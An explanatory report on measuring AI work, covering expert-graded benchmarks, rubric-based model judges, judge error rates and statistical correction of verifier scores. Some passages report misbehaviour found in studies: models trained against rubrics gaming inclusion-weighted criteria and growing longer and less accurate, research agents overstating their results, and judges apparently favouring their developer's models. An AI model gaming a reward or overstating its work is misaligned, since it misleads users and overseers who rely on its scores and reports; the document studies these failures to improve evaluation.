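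Medical advice, business documents and research papers raise the same difficulties. To score them, an evaluator needs expert judgment or a model that stands in for the experts.

### Comparison with a professional's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relies on experts. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product for each, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

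For GDPval's 220 public tasks, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more pieces of work without knowing which came from a person. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the professional's. The graders only have to say which piece is better, so unlike the workers in the study by Mertens and colleagues, they don't need to agree on what a 7 means.

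Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original study, at 47.6%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports a win rate of 70.9% for December 2025.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok occasionally named itself and Claude often wrote in the first person. Appearance also affected the results. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its documents for layout faults and other errors, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client would care about layout too, but its influence means the score doesn't measure professional knowledge alone.

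A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. The researchers showed GPT-5's losing work to other experts, whose most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better after all.

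Expert grading is expensive. Each model produced three versions of every task, and three experts graded each version, for 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages. At that rate, grading one model would cost about $170,000.

More recent scores on these tasks are Elo ratings, which compare models with one another, so they don't show how often a model beats a professional. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead, such as Claude Opus 5.5's over Kimi K3.1 Pro, means winning about 51 comparisons in 100.

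*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The grader judges whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

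The two benchmarks set similar standards, yet in the autumn of 2025 the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the other. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval's prompts contain all the context a worker needs, and the benchmark excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, on specialist software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. A claim that a model is "as good as a professional" therefore means little unless it specifies the tasks.

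### What the authors found in finished-looking papers

Research papers are especially hard to grade because a paper can look complete and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new tables of data differ from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented processors.

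The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the persona paper, the traits under study seemed hand-picked. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. A program that reran the code could have confirmed every number without detecting this error, because the error is in the step from the numbers to the conclusion. A program could easily have caught that both papers ran onto a tenth page when the conference allows nine.

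Model reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but it mixed the serious faults with many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A separate automated reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that two bad papers can't show whether a reviewer recognises quality, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

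The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But blind review at conferences is not obviously better. Twice at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, two committees reviewed the same submissions and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

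Overstatement is easier to catch when the research has a numerical target. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Of the two models that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results, but Epoch AI could compare their write-ups with the measured gains. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents had poor judgment about what their results meant, which only a reader who knew the subject could see. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

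### Writing a rubric

A rubric moves much of the experts' work to the start, since a model judge can then apply their criteria to every response.

HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations, and physicians wrote criteria for each one, such as factual accuracy, safety and communication. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach to test whether models can learn from material in the prompt. In one type of task, the model reads the laws and past cases of a fictional country and then decides a new case. Experts wrote 31,607 criteria for 1,899 tasks, or about 17 per task. They spent an average of 20 hours on each of the 500 sets of material and its tasks, or about 10,000 hours in total.

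CL-bench's experts invented or altered much of the material so that models could not rely on memory, and one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the material. Inventing material also makes answers easier to score, because the person who made up a country's laws can say what they mean. Experts would still disagree about a real legal question. GPT-5.1, the best model at the benchmark's launch, solved 23.7% of the tasks.

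The judge usually decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the harness combines the decisions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give desirable features positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. Their score is

(weights of desirable features present + weights of undesirable features avoided) ÷ total weight,

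with all weights counted as positive in the sum.

Under this formula, several minor successes can make up for a serious failure. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this by marking some criteria as essential. A response that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, scores zero.

Requiring a response to meet every criterion is stricter still, but it means a single mistake by the judge can fail a good response. Suppose a response meets all 17 of its criteria, and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each one. If those errors are independent, the response passes only about 71% of the time (0.98¹⁷ ≈ 0.71).

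A program can check some criteria without a judge's opinion. Yu and colleagues work with questions about images, where a criterion might be that the response gives the right time on a clock. A model extracts the time from the response, and a program compares it with the key. The model isn't given the key, because it might copy the answer. Only criteria that need interpretation go to a model judge. Models trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models trained only with verifiable rewards.

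Rubrics seem to work better than asking a judge for one overall rating. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained models with each kind of feedback, and the best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench is scored with rubrics, so the GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence that the models improved. Rubric quality also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from the same work in which models scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics written without a reference answer, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one.

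### A misread criterion and a missing one

A response can get an undeserved score because the judge misreads a criterion or because the rubric leaves out something important. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks which painkiller to use for a sore knee. The rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen and explains that it raises the risk of bleeding | 5 |
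| Suggests paracetamol instead | 3 |
| Recommends seeing a doctor if the pain continues | 2 |

Response A meets two of the three criteria but advises against ibuprofen without saying why, so it should score 5 out of 10. A careless judge sees the warning, overlooks the missing explanation and gives full marks. A more careful judge would notice the omission and correct the score.

Response B meets all three criteria but tells the patient to take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual maximum and enough to damage the liver. Even a perfect judge has to give it full marks, because the rubric doesn't mention the dose. The author has to fix this in the rubric, for example by adding "recommends an unsafe dose" with a weight of −10. The total weight is then 20. Response A scores 15, with 5 for what it includes and 10 for avoiding the unsafe dose, and response B scores 10, all for what it includes.

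| Response | Careless judge, original rubric | Careful judge, original rubric | Careful judge, revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no explanation | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| B: dangerous dose | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The revised rubric ranks the responses correctly, but it would also give a blank page 50%, since a blank page doesn't recommend an unsafe dose. The rubric's writer also had to think of this mistake in advance, and it is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong.

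Response A's fault is common. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger judges all disagreed, and had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong. In 36% of the cases, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response left unsaid or unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weaker of two judges made about seven times as many errors as the stronger, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

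### A better judge with the same rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether a good judge can make up for an incomplete rubric. They trained a small model on medical questions, using a judge that agreed with a panel of leading models on about 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model's responses with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

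On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults or being correct. After training, the model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but a slightly smaller share of the others. Its responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

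A stronger judge reduced the drop in quality but did not eliminate it. Overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

The HealthBench score of the model trained with the strong judge kept rising until the end of training. This doesn't establish whether the model's medical advice improved, because about 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also for including something, but a developer could easily have reported it as an improvement.

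*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar result in clinical consultation. Two judges from different developers, neither of which saw a rubric, compared a model's responses from before and after it was trained with one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in nearly all. When one judge scored the same responses on two sets of criteria, the trained model gained on coverage but lost on the physicians' criteria. Only the criteria changed, so they must account for the difference.

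Both studies use models to judge responses without a rubric, so doctors might disagree with the verdicts. But model judges tend to favour long responses, so their preference for the shorter ones in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues is more convincing. A model not trained on a rubric has less chance to exploit the rubric's gaps, though its score will still miss any faults the rubric omits.

### How often model judges are wrong

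Mahmoud and colleagues compared individual judges with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The figures are percentages of all verdicts on single criteria:

| Judge | Agrees (medicine) | Agrees (science) | Wrongly passes (medicine) | Wrongly passes (science) | Wrongly fails (medicine) | Wrongly fails (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
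| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Gupta and Joshi cite the figures for GPT-4o-mini as evidence that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting. The model did make more false acceptances than false rejections. But the original paper calls these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, when they are shares of all criteria, since they add up to 100% with the agreement figure. A false-positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the judge passes. If 30% of the medical criteria were met, which is close to the share in the study's training experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10.3 of every 70 unmet criteria (15%) and wrongly failed 6.8 of every 30 met ones (23%). On that assumption, it was more likely to fail a met criterion than to pass an unmet one,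 and it made more false acceptances only because more criteria were unmet.

A judge can also err more often as a model trains against it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the whole panel at first rejected 39% of the medical criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, and 65% by the end of training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

Judges differ most on borderline cases. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria on which four good judges disagreed. On the harder half, the best judge, o3, scored 84.81% and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 55.65%. These figures average a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing would score 50%. Gupta and Joshi give the same range but attribute it to 18 judges, which is the number tested on at least one half. *RubricEval* lists 12 for the harder half.

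o3's first place in that ranking is doubtful because it was one of two models that settled the labels for the harder half. Gemini 3 Pro, which did not help set those labels, came close behind with 83.04%. People agreed with only 85% of a sample of the benchmark's labels, so small differences between good judges mean little. Pan and colleagues had left out the easy cases, so the low scores don't describe a judge's ordinary work. In a preliminary test, four judges matched human labels 96.6% of the time when they were unanimous, but their majority vote matched only 69.5% of the time when they were split. Judges did better when they considered one criterion at a time and gave their reasons.

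Some judges pass responses with no content. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase passed 80.6% of the time with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 14.6% of the time with GPT-4o.

### Nine judges and two votes

Taking a vote among several judges is a good way to avoid one judge's mistakes if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven developers on deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

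Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if r is 1 they are worth one. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even a panel of a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6.

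The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, the panel was right only 90.9% of the time.

People often disagree about these sentences, which are very different from medical advice or legal memos, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when judges chose the better of two responses, which is closer to how evaluators use them. Human raters provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets of sentences. An evaluator with the budget for nine model judges would probably get better results from two or three and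 some human grading.

### When experts disagree too

The best defence of model judges is that experts also disagree with one another. Pairs of experts grading GDPval agreed 70.8% of the time, with partial credit when only one of them called a tie. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. Coin tosses would give 50% if there were no ties, so the automated grader had about three-quarters of the experts' advantage over chance. The leading models on the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another in HealthBench. An evaluator who would trust one expert's verdict has little reason to reject a model judge that agrees with experts equally well.

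This argument is stronger for one verdict than for a whole benchmark. If three experts each make random mistakes on 20% of comparisons, their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. Running a model judge three times doesn't help if it is wrong on the same 20% every time.

A judge's mistakes can also favour particular models. GDPval's automated grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts when grading work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. Such a judge could agree with experts as often as experts agree with each other and still rank the wrong model first. Evaluators should therefore measure agreement separately for each model they test, and they can use a sample of expert grades to statistically correct the judge's other grades.

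Experts sometimes disagree without either being wrong. Two lawyers may give the same lease memo different grades because one accepts more risk. Averaging their grades hides this difference, but publishing each grade with the reasons for it would let readers see it.

### Work that experts cannot assess

Experts may eventually be unable to tell whether a model's work is good. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a method for that situation. It relies on the fact that a person who can't check a 50-page argument may still be able to check one alleged mistake in it. The method has four steps:

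1. A model writes a question and its own answer. Other models look for faults in both, and one confirmed fault removes the question.
2. A second model answers the question.
3. The first model either accepts the answer or points to a specific fault, such as a counterexample or a missing step.
4. The two models can debate the alleged fault, and other models then vote on whether it is real. If they aren't unanimous, a person decides.

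An answer counts as correct if nobody has shown a fault in it. Marro and colleagues then rate the models with a formula much like the one for chess ratings:

chance that an answer survives = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s − d)),

where s is the strength of the model that answers and d is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If s is larger by 1, the chance is about 73%. The method estimates both numbers from the results, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard a question is.

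The researchers tested the method with eight models and 352 mathematics questions. People with advanced degrees spent about 90 hours settling disputes. The resulting ratings ranked the models much as three mathematics competitions did, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. When they replaced the people with GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight models, the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that a weak judge can recognise a mistake once a stronger model has pointed it out.

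The method depends on a wrong answer containing a mistake that someone can check on its own, as is usually the case in mathematics and programming. In the research papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, concluding that "no signal exists" because a few signals failed would count as such a mistake, but another of the reviewers' complaints, that the work was of limited interest, would not. Marro and colleagues warn against using the method where this condition fails, and say that its use in ethics, creative writing and policy analysis is an open question.

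At least one of the critics must also find the mistake. If all the models make the same mistake, the wrong answer survives, and Kohli's results suggest that shared mistakes are common. Marro and colleagues looked for pairs of surviving answers that contradicted each other, since at least one of each pair must be wrong. They found contradictions in 4.23% of pairs overall, and in no more than 0.4% of pairs from two leading models. But two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so this test can't detect shared mistakes, which are the errors that matter most here.

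The experiment also used questions that people could still assess, at least with help. GPT-3.5 stood in for people judging models more capable than themselves, but it only settled disputes that stronger models had already narrowed to a single point. Nobody knows yet whether people could settle such disputes about work far beyond their own understanding.

### The tasks that never become benchmarks

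Benchmark makers have good reasons to prefer tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues list 15 selected evaluations and demonstrations of AI doing AI research. In 12, the agent works towards a fixed measure or an automatic grader scores the result, and the other three rely on human reviewers. Agents have beaten human experts on some tasks with a fixed measure, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, but agents failed on the two open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

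This selection can make a model look closer to replacing a worker than it is. Suppose half the tasks in a job are easy to check, and a model succeeds on 90% of those and 40% of the rest. The model will score 90% on a benchmark made from the checkable half, but it can do only 65% of the job. The score may also rise faster than the model's usefulness, because developers can train on the checkable tasks. The error could be small for a job that is mostly checkable work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known measure.

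Expert grading only partly removes this bias. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations in which at least 60% of the work was digital, and they wrote unusually complete instructions. When they cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context, and working out context is a large part of many jobs. Their automated grader excludes another 12 of the 220 public tasks, including some that need internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the public tasks involve 25 of the 35 skills in a US government database of occupations, but only 208 of the 1,470 work tasks it lists, or 14%.

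## How verifier errors change a reported score

Three numbers are enough to calculate how far a verifier's scores are likely to be off. The true success rate, p, is the share of a model's responses that are right. The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong responses that the verifier passes, and the false rejection rate, b, is the share of right responses that it fails.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

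The responses that pass are the right ones that the verifier recognises, which make up p(1 − b) of the total, and the wrong ones that it accepts, which make up (1 − p)a. The reported rate, q, is their sum:

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so p = 0.80. The verifier passes 2% of wrong answers (a = 0.02) and fails 10% of right ones (b = 0.10), which are roughly the rates researchers have measured for rule-based checkers of mathematical answers. It passes 720 of the 800 right answers and 4 of the 200 wrong ones, so the reported score is 72.4%, which is 7.6 points too low.

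Verifier errors can also raise a score. With these error rates, a model that is right 5% of the time scores 6.4%, because it gives so many wrong answers that false acceptances outnumber false rejections. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate p equals a ÷ (a + b), which is about 17% here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a more lenient judge, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Such a judge overstates the score of every model whose true rate is below 75%.

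Rearranging the formula gives q = a + (1 − a − b)p, so each extra point of true accuracy adds 1 − a − b points to the score. A true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 8.8 points under the first verifier and to 6 under the lenient judge. The better model still scores higher if the verifier has the same error rates for both.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose model A gets 80% of the questions right but often writes its answers in a form that the checker can't read, so the checker rejects 10% of its right answers. Model B gets only 78% right, but it uses the expected form and loses just 2% of its right answers. If a is 0.02 for both, B's reported rate is

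0.78 × 0.98 + 0.22 × 0.02 = 0.769.

B appears to lead by 76.9% to 72.4%, although A solved more problems. Differences of this size are realistic because Xin found that false rejections depend heavily on the form of the answer and the checker's settings.

Model judges can also reverse a ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The usual 95% confidence intervals for Gemma's lead over Qwen were entirely below zero for both judges, so they gave no sign that the ranking might be wrong.

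### Working back to the true rate

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (q − a) ÷ (1 − a − b).

In the first example, (0.724 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88 = 0.80, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for model judges.

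The denominator is the share of right answers that the verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. When a + b equals 1, the verifier passes both equally often, so its score is the same however good the model is, and no formula can recover p. When a + b is close to 1, small errors become large ones. If q is off by 1 point, the estimate of p is off by 1.1 points when the denominator is 0.88 and by 10 points when it is 0.1. For Gemma's biology answers, Fiedler estimated the denominator at only 0.09 with one of the judges, and the corrected intervals covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

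*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge can be accurate overall and still be useless for correcting a reported score. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer gives the right verdict 90% of the time. But it passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, and the correction divides by the difference between those two rates, which is zero.

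The correction also fails if a and b come from a different model. Suppose an evaluator measures them on model A and also uses them for model B. B's corrected score is (0.769 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88, or 85.1%, against 80.0% for A, so B's false lead grows from 4.5 points to 5.1. A shared correction cannot fix a reversed ranking, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a shared correction increased Gemma's false deficits from 12.7 and 11.5 points to 33.0 and 21.8.

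### Error rates that vary with the model and the problem

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge answers from all 15, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, in mathematics and in the two other subjects tested. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong models are more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

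Reusing error rates measured on an older model is risky because a judge's error rates can differ between models. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers from both an older model and a newer, stronger one, but a, the share of wrong answers it passes, is 0.32 for the older model and 0.83 for the newer one. If the newer model is right 60% of the time, its reported score is 90.2%. Correcting that score with the older model's a raises it to 92.4%, further from the true 60%.

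A judge with an answer key should miss far fewer errors, so these rates don't apply to most benchmarks with short answers. Rule-based checkers tend to make the opposite error of rejecting right answers, and Huang and colleagues found that they do this more often as models improve. The same model could therefore score too low with a rule-based checker and too high with a judge that has no key.

Error rates also depend on the problem's difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges tested by Zhou and colleagues rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. Judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and on hard problems their own solution is often wrong. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. The judges' ability to catch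 wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Because of this, two models can have different false rejection rates even if the judge treats them identically on every problem. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems are easy and half are hard, with the two rejection rates above:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on easy problems | 95% | 98% |
| Right answers on hard problems | 40% | 80% |
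| True success rate | 67.5% | 89.0% |
| Share of right answers rejected | 15% | 22% |
| Reported rate, leaving out false acceptances | 57.4% | 69.1% |

More of the stronger model's right answers are to hard problems, so the verifier wrongly rejects a larger share of them, and the model's lead shrinks from 21.5 points to 11.7. An evaluator could correct the scores on easy and hard problems separately, but would need enough expert labels for each group.

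### When most failures are the verifier's fault

As a model improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, but the verifier goes on rejecting right ones. A growing share of the reported failures are therefore the verifier's mistakes. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, the figures are:

| True success rate | Reported rate | Share of reported failures that are right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 9% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 29% |
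| 95% | 85.6% | 66% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 91% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 100% |

A perfect model gives no wrong answers, so the formula reduces to q = 1 − b, and its score can't exceed 90%. A model that improves from 95% to 99% correct eliminates four-fifths of its errors, but its reported score rises by only 3.5 points. Someone who saw only the scores might think progress had nearly stopped. A plateau among the leading models is therefore a good reason to audit a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

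Such an audit also takes less work when the model is strong. An expert who reviews 100 failures from the 99% model will find about 91 verifier errors, compared with about 9 in 100 failures from the 50% model.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few expert labels

Evaluators rarely know a and b in advance, but experts can grade a random sample of responses. Suppose a verifier has scored 10,000 of a model's responses and passed 72.4%. Experts and the verifier then both grade another 500 responses from the same model:

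| | Right, according to experts | Wrong, according to experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes | 369 | 2 | 371 |
| Verifier fails | 41 | 88 | 129 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

From this table, b is 41 ÷ 410, or 0.10, and a is 2 ÷ 90, or about 0.022. The inverted formula then gives a corrected score of 80.0%. Lee and colleagues calculate an interval for this kind of estimate from its standard error, which is approximately

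√[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + p²b(1 − b)/m₁] ÷ (1 − a − b),

where n is the number of automatic verdicts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right responses that the experts labelled. The three terms under the root come from the uncertainty in q, a and b. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 2.9 points here. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples.

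Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the expert labels. If the verifier scored a million responses instead of 10,000, the interval would narrow only from ±2.9 to ±2.7 points.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels to estimate the verifier's average error, then corrects the full-set score by that amount. The experts passed 82.0% of the 500 labelled responses and the verifier passed 74.2%, so the verifier's score was 7.8 points too low. Adding 7.8 points to its full-set score of 72.4% gives 80.2%, with an interval of ±2.6 points.

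The expert labels alone would give 82.0% ± 3.4 points, and the experts would need to grade more than 800 responses to narrow the interval to ±2.6. The verifier helps because it passed slightly more of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that correct answers were slightly overrepresented in the sample.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the verifier counts:

estimate = experts' pass rate + λ × (verifier's pass rate on the full set − its pass rate on the sample).

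Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the verifier. The best value here is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 80.8% ± 2.2 points. If the verifier is nearly useless, the best λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies on the experts. The inverted formula becomes unreliable in that case because it divides by a number close to zero.

Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for every model, which is a drawback. Lee and colleagues prefer the inverted formula because it lets an evaluator reuse old labels, even if the labelled set has a different share of right answers, as long as a and b haven't changed. Reusing labels is risky because there is evidence that a and b do change. An evaluator should at least label some of each model's responses and check that the error rates match before using the same rates for different models.

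Fiedler's results also favour using separate labels for each model. On mathematics questions, the true gap between Gemma and Qwen was only 0.3 points. The two judges' raw scores put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, and a shared correction widened these gaps to 8.9 and 5.7. PPI++, which used separate labels, put Gemma less than a point behind, with intervals that included a tie. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8. With judges this poor, the estimates depended mainly on the labelled questions, which may not have been typical of the rest.

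In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labels to get an interval less than 10 points wide with their lenient judge. In their simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 automatic verdicts, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except where the two kinds of error happened to cancel.

Sometimes it is better to leave out the judge and use only human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. For all seven, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels to correct the judge's scores with the inverted formula. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using as a judge.

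Most of these methods assume that evaluators choose the responses without regard to earlier results. A leaderboard may instead use the votes so far to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to that case. None of the methods corrects the experts' mistakes. If experts would disagree about a legal memo, the corrected score estimates only how the chosen experts would grade it.

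Fiedler recommends that evaluators report whether they corrected the score, how many labels they used for the correction, whether they used the same labels for several models, and what error rates they estimated from those labels. Many evaluators currently publish only the judge's raw score.

### Auditing only the failures

When evaluators suspect that a verifier is too strict, they often recheck only the responses it failed. In the first example, experts would find 80 right answers among the 276 failures, or 29%. The false rejection rate, b, is only 10%, because it is the share of right answers that fail, or 80 out of 800. The share of failures that are right also depends on the model. In the table of success rates above, it ranges from 9% to 100% although b stays the same. The same caution applies to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which covered only tasks that its model often failed.

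Adding the 80 answers back gives a score of 80.4%, slightly above the true 80%, because it still includes the 4 false acceptances. Regrading only the failures always leaves the score too high by (1 − p)a. That is 0.4 points here, but it would be 15 points with the lenient judge and a model that is right half the time. A developer that rechecks only its own model's failures also gains an unfair advantage over rivals.

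It is better to sample both groups and weight the results. Suppose experts review 100 passes and find 1 wrong answer, then review 100 failures and find 29 right ones. The estimate is

0.724 × 0.99 + 0.276 × 0.29 = 0.797.

The experts can spend more of their time on the failures if errors are more common there, as long as the weights still reflect the size of each group.

### What the errors do in training

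When the verifier's verdict serves as the reward in training, a right answer receives 1 − b on average and a wrong one receives a. The difference is 1 − a − b, so random errors weaken the training signal by the same factor that shrinks the gap between two models' scores. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model of training to predict that accuracy rises when the difference is positive, stays the same when it is zero and falls when it is negative. Their experiments on programming tasks found the turning point where they had predicted. In theory, random errors only delay learning if the difference is positive, but real training runs end after a limited time, so a delay can still lower the final accuracy.

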